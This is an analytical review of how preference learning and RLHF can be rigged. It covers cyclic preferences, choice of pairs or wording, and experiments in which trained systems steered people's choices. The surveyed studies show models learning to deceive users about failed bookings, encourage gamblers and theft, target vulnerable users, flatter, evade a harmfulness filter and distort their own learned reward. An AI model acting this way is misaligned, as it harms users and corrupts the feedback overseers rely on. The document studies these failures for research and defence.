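- Today, the person sells a ticket for 60 cents. It pays $1 if the statement is true.
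- Today, the person buys a note for 70 cents. Tomorrow it will pay an amount equal to their new probability, such as 80 cents for a probability of 0.8.
- Tomorrow, the person buys back the ticket at a price equal to their new probability.

The note pays exactly what the ticket costs to buy back. The person has therefore received 60 cents and paid 70, so they lose 10 cents whether or not the statement is true. If they expected their probability to fall, the bookmaker would reverse the deals.

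The person can avoid the loss by refusing to bet. The bookmaker also needs to know which way the person expects to change. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bookmaker is guaranteed a profit from people who don't update by conditionalization only if those people have a definite expectation about how they will update.

A person whose present beliefs are reasonable can still be open to a Dutch book. For example, a bookmaker could profit from someone who rightly expects wine to make them overconfident about driving. Briggs calls this kind of vulnerability self-doubt, as distinct from incoherence, though the bookmaker makes the same profit from either. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* argues that Briggs's test for separating the two sets the bar for coherence too high.

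Briggs also shows how to correct for an expected bias. Suppose you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and you know he will completely convince you of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, your probability of heads should be 0.95, the 90% chance that he knows plus a 5% chance of a lucky guess, so you should subtract 0.05 from the certainty you expect to feel. A value learner could correct for slanted answers in the same way, but only if it knew how slanted they were.

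### Leaving out a comparison

In Condorcet's example, raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to many comparisons of A with B and of B with C, but none of A with C. It scores A log 2 above B and B log 2 above C, so A is 2 log 2 above C, which means odds of 4 to 1. The model ranks A first and predicts that A beats C with probability 0.8, when the true probability is 1/3.

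Leaving out a different pair puts a different option first:

| Pairs shown | Learned ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A beats C, 0.8 | 1/3 |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | B beats A, 0.8 | 1/3 |
| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | C beats B, 0.8 | 1/3 |

Whoever chooses the pairs can therefore choose the winner, even though the learner has correct data on every pair it sees.

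Asking about one pair less often is enough to steer the inferred preferences. If 40% of comparisons are A–B, 40% are B–C and 20% are C–A, the best-fitting scores put A about 0.17 above B and 0.34 above C. Training can magnify these small gaps. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and three responses that started out equally likely, the trained policy would give A about five times as often as B and 29 times as often as C.

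Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting a Bradley–Terry model minimizes the average divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the true probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fit can match every pair at once, so the weights don't matter as long as enough comparisons connect the options. Choosing which pairs to compare can therefore steer the inferred preferences only when the true preferences don't fit a single set of scores.

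But a good fit doesn't prove that values are coherent. Pukdee and colleagues show that comparisons always fit the Bradley–Terry model if the winning responses come from one source and the losing responses come independently from another. A response's score is then the log of the ratio between how often the winners' source produces it and how often the losers' source does. Developers who build synthetic data this way could produce any scores they like by choosing the two sources.

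Choosing pairs can also hide what most people want when every individual is consistent. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study users with different utilities who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. Here is a numerical version of one of their constructions, in which a user's log-odds are five times the difference in utility:

| Users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
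|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.194** | **0.03** | **0.97** |

A is more than six times as valuable as B on average, and users choose A over B 71% of the time. But B beats C in 3.6% of comparisons, while A beats C in only 3.2%, because the few users who like B like it so much. If nearly all the data consist of comparisons with C, the reward model will score B above A. This wouldn't matter if the policy could give C, the best response, but training will push it towards B if it has to stay close to a starting policy that almost never gives C.

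With these numbers, the reversal requires an extreme choice of pairs, in which fewer than about one comparison in 220 is between A and B. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss from RLHF can be unlimited in the worst case for some ways of sampling pairs. They warn that Chatbot Arena's rankings could suffer because it shows new and highly ranked models more often, though they don't measure the effect.

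*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) had a learner ask a designer to compare reward functions, choosing each question to be as informative as possible. But some ways of choosing questions could miss a cycle by accident. After learning about A–B and B–C, a learner that always asks about the pair it is least sure of would never ask about A–C, because it already predicts that answer with 80% confidence. A learner that chooses questions to reduce its uncertainty about the scores would tend to ask about A–C, because it has never tested that pair directly.

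### Choosing the wording

Steering by wording doesn't require a cycle, or even a third option. Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer A or B, and an agent can ask about it in two ways:

| | Says "A" if they prefer A | Says "A" if they prefer B | Says "A" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Wording 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The 30-point gap between the overall figures is within the range of framing effects that researchers have found with the disease problem.

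If the learner knows these probabilities, the agent's choice of wording affects how much the learner finds out but can't shift its belief on average. With wording 1, the learner's belief that the person prefers A rises from 0.5 to 0.64 after an "A" and falls to 0.17 after a "B". With wording 2, it rises to 0.63 or falls to 0.42. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the average is 0.5 for both wordings, as the martingale property requires.

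Now suppose the learner assumes that people say "A" with probability 0.8 if they prefer A and 0.2 if they prefer B, whatever the wording. Its belief will be 0.8 after an "A" and 0.2 after a "B", so its average belief depends on the wording:

- Wording 1: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62
- Wording 2: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

This learner is coherent by its own standards. It assigns equal probability to the answers "A" and "B", so it expects its belief to stay at 0.5 on average. The agent has better information and can predict which way the learner's belief will move. If the agent also pursues whatever goal the learner infers, the learning process is riggable.

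The agent can gain from its choice of wording if one goal is easier to achieve. Suppose doing A is worth 10 points to someone who prefers A, doing B is worth 1 point to someone who prefers B, and the wrong action is worth nothing. Under the learner's beliefs, doing A is always the better choice, even after the person says "B". The learner expects A to score 6.2 on average with wording 1 and 4.4 with wording 2, although its true average is 5 with both. The agent would therefore sacrifice up to 1.8 points to use wording 1, with no benefit to the person.

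Asking more questions makes the problem worse. If the agent keeps using wording 1 and each answer is independent, a person who prefers A will eventually convince the learner of it. A person who prefers B gives each answer half the time, so the learner is as likely to lean towards A as towards B. Across both kinds of people, the learner's average probability that the person prefers A therefore approaches 0.75. With wording 2, it approaches 0.25.

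The agent can steer the learner even more effectively by choosing when to stop. Suppose the person prefers B, and the agent keeps using wording 1 until the learner assigns 94% probability to A. This takes two more "A" answers than "B" answers. The agent reaches that point within 20 questions about 66% of the time, and is certain to reach it eventually if the number of questions is unlimited. A learner that used the true probabilities would reach 94% confidence in the wrong preference at most one time in 16, however the agent chose its wording and whenever it stopped.

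### Four premises

Both kinds of steering depend on the same four premises:

1. People's answers, or which answers the learner sees, depend on something the agent controls.
2. The learner misreads that dependence.
3. The agent predicts it correctly. Trial and error can be enough, without any explicit theory of how people answer.
4. The agent is scored by the values that the learner infers.

If only the first two hold, the learner can still reach a distorted conclusion, but only by accident. The last two give the agent the ability and the incentive to cause the distortion.

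| Premise | Frozen reward model | Repeated RLHF | Live user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent affects the answers | No | Yes, through the responses it generates | Yes, through options, wording, order and timing |
| Learner misreads the effect | Probably, but the agent can't use it | Probably, if preferences don't fit the model | Probably, unless it models wording and order |
| Agent predicts the effect | Makes no difference | Possible, but ordinary training doesn't teach it | Possible, by trial and error with many users |
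| Learned values score the agent | Yes, but they are fixed | Only in later rounds | Yes, if training counts later feedback |

**Frozen reward model.** In a single round of RLHF, raters finish before training against the reward model begins. Nothing the policy does can change the scores, so the first premise fails. Developers can still distort the scores by choosing which pairs raters compare and how the questions are worded, and so can an AI system that makes those choices for them.

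Steering differs from exploiting existing errors in the reward model. In Christian and colleagues' tests, one reward model scored "LOVE" much higher than "love", so a policy could raise its score by writing in capitals. Steering instead creates a new reward model that is easier to satisfy. Scores can rise in both cases, so developers could check by scoring the new behaviour with an older reward model. If the old model also gives it a high score, the policy may have found an error that was already there. If only the new model does, the feedback collected in between has changed the scores, perhaps because raters learned something or because of steering.

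*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when developers repeat RLHF and collect new comparisons after each round, the optimized policy can change which pairs raters see. This can have strange effects even without any incentive to steer the inferred preferences.

Suppose raters have the two-thirds cycle, and the current policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. If developers draw pairs at random from its responses, about 94% of the comparisons between different responses involve A. Raters prefer C to A and A to B, so the new reward model ranks C first. If each new policy gives the top-ranked response 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, the next reward model will rank B first, and the one after that will rank A first again. The top-ranked response keeps changing even though the raters' preferences stay the same. Keeping the old comparisons in the training data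 would dampen these changes.

Deliberate steering is less likely here, because the policy in each round trains against the current reward model and is not rewarded for its effect on the next one. That could change if developers selected training runs by their scores several rounds later. A model might also steer without such training if it understood the process and had a goal that depended on the result.

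All four premises can hold when a system keeps learning from users while it talks to them, because the system decides what to ask and how to ask it. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that gets an indirect reward when a user enters a secret password correctly, which gives it an incentive to tell the user the password while supposedly asking for it.

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to meeting the fourth premise. Carroll and colleagues point out that such systems usually maximize total engagement, such as clicks, and that each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The system can then learn how users change, as it would any other part of its environment. But a system that adds up clicks may have no separate model of what people value, in which case it has an incentive to change the user rather than to mislead a learner.

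Freezing a separate reward model for each user would remove the incentive to steer the learner, but the system could then keep optimizing for preferences the user would otherwise have changed. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants at the start and then optimizes for it. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

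### Could the learner allow for the bias?

The learner in the wording example goes wrong only because it has the wrong probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate people's biases from their values, so the learner can't correct the error just by inferring both from what people do.

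They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Even a learner that knew exactly what the person would do in every situation couldn't work out the reward function, because any reward function fits the behaviour if it comes with the right planner. Four explanations always fit:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
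|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Does the same things whatever the rewards |
| To do exactly what they do | Always picks the action with the highest reward |
| To avoid everything they do | Always picks the action with the lowest reward |
| The opposite of their real values | Responds to any reward as they really would to its opposite |

Favouring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when faced with this kind of ambiguity, doesn't help here. Any explanation has to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a program that just describes the behaviour. The first three explanations add almost nothing to such a program, so they are among the simplest. The fourth only adds two minus signs to the true explanation, so it is almost as simple as the true one.

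The true explanation is probably more complex than the first three. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of people's biases would have to include the size of that effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it.

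For example, suppose 40% of people in a survey answer "A" to both wordings of a question, 30% answer "B" to both, and the other 30% answer "A" to wording 1 but "B" to wording 2. The people who switch might prefer A and be misled by wording 2, or prefer B and be misled by wording 1. We can't tell which by collecting more answers to the same two wordings. Xing found that it can be similarly unclear whether ratings reflect the value of responses or raters' attention and habits.

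Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning values. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Designers could build in such normative assumptions, for example that what people say after careful thought counts for more than their first reaction. Choosing these assumptions is difficult because people's judgments about their own values can depend on the order of the questions, so asking them which of their answers are mistakes could bring back the original problem.

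Another approach is to look at how a person decides. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money and think she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think from his confident play that his hand is better. She would call in either case, but her reasoning would differ, so seeing it could show which she wants. For a human Alice, this would mean identifying which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour.

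Extra measurements, such as the response times that Xing studied, may also help. But response times are behaviour too, so using them to infer values requires a further assumption, such as that people decide more slowly when two options are close in value.

These replies are about finding the right values, which is more than is needed to prevent an agent from steering by wording. Suppose a learner in the survey example has accurate frequencies for each pattern of answers, and simply assumes that wording 2 reveals what people really want. It starts with a probability of 0.4 that a person prefers A. Under wording 1, an answer of "A" raises this probability to 0.57, and an answer of "B" lowers it to zero. Since 70% of people answer "A", the average probability after the question is still 0.4. Under wording 2, either answer makes the learner certain, and the average is again 0.4.

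A learner that trusts wording 1 instead would have an average belief of 0.7 under both wordings. At least one of these learners is wrong about what people want, but an agent can't shift either learner's average belief by choosing between the wordings, because both learners correctly predict how people will answer each one. Developers can measure how people answer each wording by assigning the wordings at random.

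So the objection holds when an agent has to choose from a short list of questions, because developers can test how people respond to each one and train the learner accordingly. But a language model that writes its own questions can choose from an almost unlimited number of wordings, most of which nobody has tested. It would gain most from the wordings where the learner's predictions are furthest from what people actually say.

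## Experiments in which systems steered human choices and feedback

Researchers have tested some of the four premises behind steering separately, sometimes with real people and sometimes with language models standing in for them.

### Steering people with a model of how they choose

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built systems that learned to push people towards particular choices. Because training such a system directly on people would take far too many trials, the researchers recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to steer its choices. They then tested the adversary on new people.

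In one task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and saw a smiley face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't favor one by assigning it more rewards. The network learned from 484 people's choices, and the adversary was then tested on 157 others. On average, they chose its target square 70% of the time.

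The adversary's main tactic was to put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them.

Dezfouli and colleagues compared the 70% rate at which people chose the target with an even split, not with the rate in a group given random rewards. They also used simulations to check whether the adversary needed an accurate model of the chooser. The adversary trained to steer people got a network that imitated them to choose the target 76% of the time, but got a standard learning algorithm to do so only 55% of the time. An adversary trained to steer that algorithm reached 73% with the algorithm and 58% with the network.

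These choices would mislead a value learner that didn't account for the adversary. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to them would score the target square 0.85 points above the other, although neither was better. The choices don't show that people were irrational, because always choosing either square would have earned 25 rewards, and it's sensible to favour a square that seems to be giving rewards.

In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about each person's performance. People made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random (p < 0.001). The adversary had moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The effect is small, but this task had a proper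 control group, and the result shows that a system can exploit order without adapting to the individual.

The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary, trained to maximize its own earnings, repaid generously at first and then much less. It earned significantly more from 209 people than a partner that repaid at random. Some of that gain could have come from keeping more of each investment, so the earnings alone don't show how far it changed people's behaviour. Another adversary, trained to equalize earnings, left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the random partner did, and people invested more with it as the game went on.

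*Attractor Inversion*, a later paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, replaces the predictive network with a much smaller one that is easier to interpret, and proposes a way to audit whether a reward schedule is steering people.

### Changing the explanation but not the advice

A system that talks to people controls the information they see, which is similar to choosing the wording of a question. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested this kind of influence on people making decisions with AI advice. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. They saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation of how much each feature had supposedly contributed to it.

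Li and Yin collected decisions from 42 to 80 people per task and trained a small network to predict them, with 65% to 79% accuracy. They then searched for explanations that the network predicted would lead people to a target decision. They kept the recommendations the same and required each altered explanation to still support the recommendation overall.

The targets were deliberately unfair. In the income task, for example, the altered explanations aimed to make people judge men as high earners and women as low earners. The researchers compared 310 people who saw altered explanations with 603 who saw explanations from two standard methods. For each condition, they measured the gap between groups in wrong yes answers and in wrong no answers. The altered explanations significantly widened the gap in wrong yes answers for income and reoffending, and the gap in wrong no answers for biased text.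 The effect in the toxicity task was only marginal (p < 0.1).

Three of the eight combinations of task and error showed significant results. This is more than chance would usually produce, but the method worked on only some measures. Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones, but each person saw only one kind and couldn't compare the two.

Li and Yin also used the method to steer people towards decisions more likely to be correct, and accuracy improved significantly in three of the four tasks. A system can therefore use the same model of human behaviour to help people or mislead them, depending on which decisions it steers them towards.

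Both studies support the claims that people's choices depend on things a system controls and that a system can learn to predict these effects. However, the designers set the targets, and no learner inferred people's values from the results. The altered explanations also gave people false information about the AI system's reasons, so people weren't just responding to a different wording of the same information.

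### Language models trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to get good ratings from simulated users. This training rewarded the model for finding its own ways to influence the users' feedback.

The users were language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, each with a user's message and sometimes a personal history. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or GPT-4o-mini in one setting, took the user's perspective and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They trained the model on these examples, generated new conversations with the updated model, and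 repeated the process.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful desire, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip or event | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
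| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, although it had already had safety training. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also mixed vulnerable users with others who rated harmful encouragement poorly. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. They tested such a small minority only in this setting.

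The model had strong clues about whom to target, because the vulnerable users' histories described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Follow-up tests changed these clues, and half the users in them were vulnerable. The model learned even faster when the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. When the opening situations were identical, the model had to infer the user's type during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

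The researchers tried two main mitigations:

- **Mixing in safety training.** Harmful behaviour remained common even when ordinary safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples. But the mixture improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.
- **Filtering the conversations.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful before the model trained on them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about success, and the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. The filter missed much of this behaviour even though its instructions mentioned that users couldn't see the booking error and that hiding it was deceptive.

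Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity often failed to detect the change. The model trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored no differently from the original model.

This is good evidence that a model can learn by trial and error which people to influence and how. But the researchers designed the settings to reward bad behaviour, and they aimed to show that it could emerge rather than measure how often it would. In longer conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

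The experiment also only partly tests steering a learner. The ratings scored the model directly, and the language model that produced them never changed. In three of the settings, the model mostly found replies that a fixed judge would overrate, much as a policy exploits errors in a frozen reward model. The advice setting comes closer to steering, because the model's reply could change what the simulated user did and therefore how the user rated the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" instead of tampering because they see it as exploiting flaws in users' ratings, not changing their values.

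They also point to a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which used real people as evaluators and found that RLHF can teach language models to mislead people into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions. Those evaluators weren't the models' users, so the models had less opportunity to tailor their answers to individuals. A search found no replication of the simulated-user experiments with newer models.

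### What happened with real users' reactions

Meta has tested training on feedback from people using its chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a reward model that predicts whether a reply will receive a "Love" reaction, which users can give by holding down on a message and choosing a heart. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with different weights on this prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned real users to one version, with at least a million prompts for each:

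| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions per million replies | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | About 1,100 | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | 2.8% | −16% |

The 28% increase for the highest weight is much too large to be chance. The evidence for the smaller increase is weaker than its p-value of 0.03 suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

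Some of the extra reactions may reflect a real improvement. Replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where many users probably want warmth. But users also often give a Love reaction as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily optimized version sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who hadn't tried to leave, which is harder to defend as an improvement. Both optimized versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

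This experiment shows that optimizing a model of users' feedback can change the feedback real users give. It doesn't show that the chatbot steered the learned reward, because the reward model was trained on past reactions and the chatbot's new replies couldn't alter it during the chatbot's training. If Meta later trained a new reward model on the new reactions, its training data would come from conversations that the chatbot had already learned to shape.

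A less controlled case comes from ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind the chatbot, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

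OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably made the problem worse.

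OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. Changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed. The account supports the view that user feedback shaped the model's behaviour, but gives no evidence that the model planned to influence that feedback.

The failure also shows why ratings are a poor way to check a model that was trained on ratings. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. If people tend to reward agreement, a model trained to agree will do well in both training and the trial.

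Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how optimization can magnify such a tendency without any planning. Sycophancy starts to increase if responses that endorse the user's belief receive a higher reward, on average, than those that don't. For example, suppose half of a model's responses agree with the user, and each scores 0.5 points higher than every response that disagrees. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this gap means 62% of raters prefer the agreeable response. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy agrees more than 99% of the time.

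RLHF may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, although that finding didn't replicate on OpenAI's models of this kind.

### AI agents respond to nudges too

When AI judges provide the feedback, a system would have to steer language models instead of people. This could be easier, because the system could test its methods on a judge many thousands of times. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) measured how 14 language models respond to the way a choice is presented, using a game that people had already played. Players choose one of several baskets of prizes. They can pay to reveal a prize's value before choosing, so it's worth revealing some values but not too many.

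In one version, the game offered players a default basket at the start. People chose this basket 88% of the time when it was the default and 51% when it wasn't. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and two other models accepted the default every time. This often improved their scores because the default was usually a good basket, but the models would presumably have accepted a bad one just as often.

Other versions of the game suggested a basket at random. People took an early suggestion 35% of the time and a late one 25%, while many models took late suggestions 42% to 77% of the time. Accepting was sometimes reasonable, because the game also revealed one of the suggested basket's valuable prizes for free. But most models earned less than people in these rounds.

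The strongest reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, didn't differ significantly from people in how often they accepted defaults or suggestions, but they were still quite sensitive to defaults. This similarity to people depended on giving the models enough computation. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults and 64% of early suggestions. In the default task, low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium reasoning cost more than 100 times as much. A developer who runs a cheap judge on millions of comparisons may therefore get one that is easier to steer.

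This last step is an inference, because Cherep and colleagues tested agents playing a game, not judges comparing responses. The newest models they tested also date from 2025. Tripathi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In their experiment, rewriting the losing response often changed a judge's preference.

### Changing the reward that a system learns

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) report the closest experiment to steering a learned reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to link the quality of its responses with an irrelevant detail. When a prompt contained "can you", the model tended to give either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the highest- and lowest-ranked response to each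 prompt.

In 41% of these pairs, only the winning response mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the losing response did. People who labelled responses in the same way produced a similar imbalance, 36% to 1.3%.

The reward model learned the opposite preference from this. When the researchers compared responses with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time. Training with this reward raised the share of responses mentioning "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. When the researchers instead picked the highest-scoring of several responses, the method also amplified sexist claims, brand promotion and expressions of self-preservation.

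The distorted reward caused only part of the increase. The habit also spread when the researchers selected responses with four independent reward models that scored text without "AI" higher, because the responses with "AI" were better. To isolate the effect of the reward, they used the distorted preference data to train two other models in which the habit was not linked to quality. Mentions of "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other, so the distorted reward did have an effect, but it was much smaller than the original increase.

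This experiment supports the claims that a model's outputs can shape the data used to learn its reward, and that the learner can draw the wrong conclusions from those data. But Hahm and colleagues built in the link between quality and the habit, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. The model also didn't choose its outputs to obtain a particular reward function.

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which a system chose questions, pairs or wordings to change its own learned reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that one reworded question led to a better learned reward function, but they chose the wording themselves.

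A direct test for steering seems feasible. Researchers could measure how people respond to two equally informative wordings of a question, then let an agent choose which to use, with a small reward penalty for the wording that makes the easier goal look more popular. They would run the test with two versions of the learner that infers people's preferences from their answers, one that ignores the effect of wording and one that allows for it. If the agent accepted the penalty only when the learner ignored wording, that would be strong evidence of steering.

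## Proposed repairs and what each one restores

Developers can delete contradictions from preference data, build models that can represent them, or collect the data more carefully. A repair can make preferences look coherent and still leave the learning process open to manipulation. Its value depends on which kind of incoherence it removes, and whether an agent that chooses which options are compared or how the questions are worded could still influence the result.

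### Deleting the judgments that form cycles

*Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Deconflicted Graph Rewards, a method for training a language model on an AI judge's comparisons. For each prompt, the language model writes several responses and the judge compares every pair. The method draws an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser, then removes the fewest arrows needed to eliminate every cycle. A response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows.

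Suppose the judge prefers A to B and C, B to C and D, and C to D, but also prefers D to A. Every cycle among these responses uses the arrow from D to A, so the method removes that one:

| Response | Wins minus losses, all judgments | Wins minus losses, without D over A |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 |
| B | +1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −2 |

Removing the preference separates A from B and C from D, two pairs that were each tied. But if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, removing any one of these three preferences breaks the cycle. The method then ranks three responses that had equal records, in an order that depends on how the software breaks the tie.

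The researchers trained Qwen3-14B this way, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The trained model scored 52.7 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 51.4 when the rewards were raw win rates. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 52.3 and 51.8. Each figure is the best score at any point in two training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. In a separate comparison, breaking cycles at random scored 51.6, compared with 51.2 for raw win rates and 52.7 for the full method.

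The benefit didn't clearly depend on the number of cycles. Depending on which of four judge prompts was used, 2.3% to 6.7% of the questions in a standard test set produced a cycle, and the gain over raw win rates was 0.6 points at both extremes. The prompt with the fewest cycles was the least accurate, at 76.8%, and the one with the most cycles was the most accurate, at 85.7%. Even so, training on raw win rates worked best with the prompt that had the fewest cycles, scoring 51.4 compared with 50.0 to 51.2 for the other three.

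*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a judge's training data. A large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compared each pair of responses from 14 language models twice, once in each order. If its choice changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie. They then found each group of responses linked by cycles, ranked the responses in it by number of wins, and kept only the comparisons that agreed with that ranking. About 80% of the data remained.

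A small model trained on the cleaned data was more consistent. The share of responses in a cycle fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, while deleting a random 20% of the data made almost no difference. Agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, or about four of the roughly 650 test questions.

These cycle figures are higher than the rates below 10% that Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4-Turbo, but the two aren't directly comparable. The figures here count every response that is part of a cycle, so a single cycle through all seven responses to a test question adds seven to the total. They also include some patterns with ties: if the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, all three responses count, though this pattern isn't necessarily a mistake.

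Both methods address incoherence across options, but neither tests whether a different wording would change the judge's answer. Deconflicted Graph Rewards can also still be steered through the choice of pairs. Suppose the judge has the three-way cycle and the language model writes two near-identical copies of B. Removing the arrow from C to A then breaks both cycles, and A gets the highest reward. Two copies of C would put B first, and two copies of A would put C first. No comparison is missing in any of these cases, but the options the language model writes determine which pairs are compared.

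### When a cycle records disagreement

Deleting cycles makes most sense if they are mistakes, which they aren't in Condorcet's example. Removing "C over A" there leaves the ranking A, B, C, which only one of the three raters holds, and discards a preference the other two share.

Yu and colleagues note that people agree on only about 66% of comparisons in one dataset, and that there may be no universally accepted way to rank answers to open-ended questions. They conclude that ambiguous comparisons make poor training data. But the same facts could be a reason to keep these comparisons, as evidence that people want different things. Filtering out inconsistent raters is at least based on contradictions within one person's answers.

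The objection is weaker for a single AI judge, whose cycles may well be errors. But a judge that learned from many people could reproduce their disagreements, and a mixture of orderings sometimes predicts a language model's choices better than one ordering does. With human data, developers can check whether a cycle reflects disagreement before deleting anything, by recording who gave each answer and having the same people judge all three pairs. If no one's own answers form a cycle, the cycle comes from disagreement between people, and the developer has to decide whose preferences count instead of treating it as noise.

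### Models that can represent cycles

The General Preference Model, from Zhang and colleagues, gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, response $i$ has two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the log-odds of choosing it over response $j$ are

$$s(i \text{ over } j) = a_i b_j - a_j b_i$$

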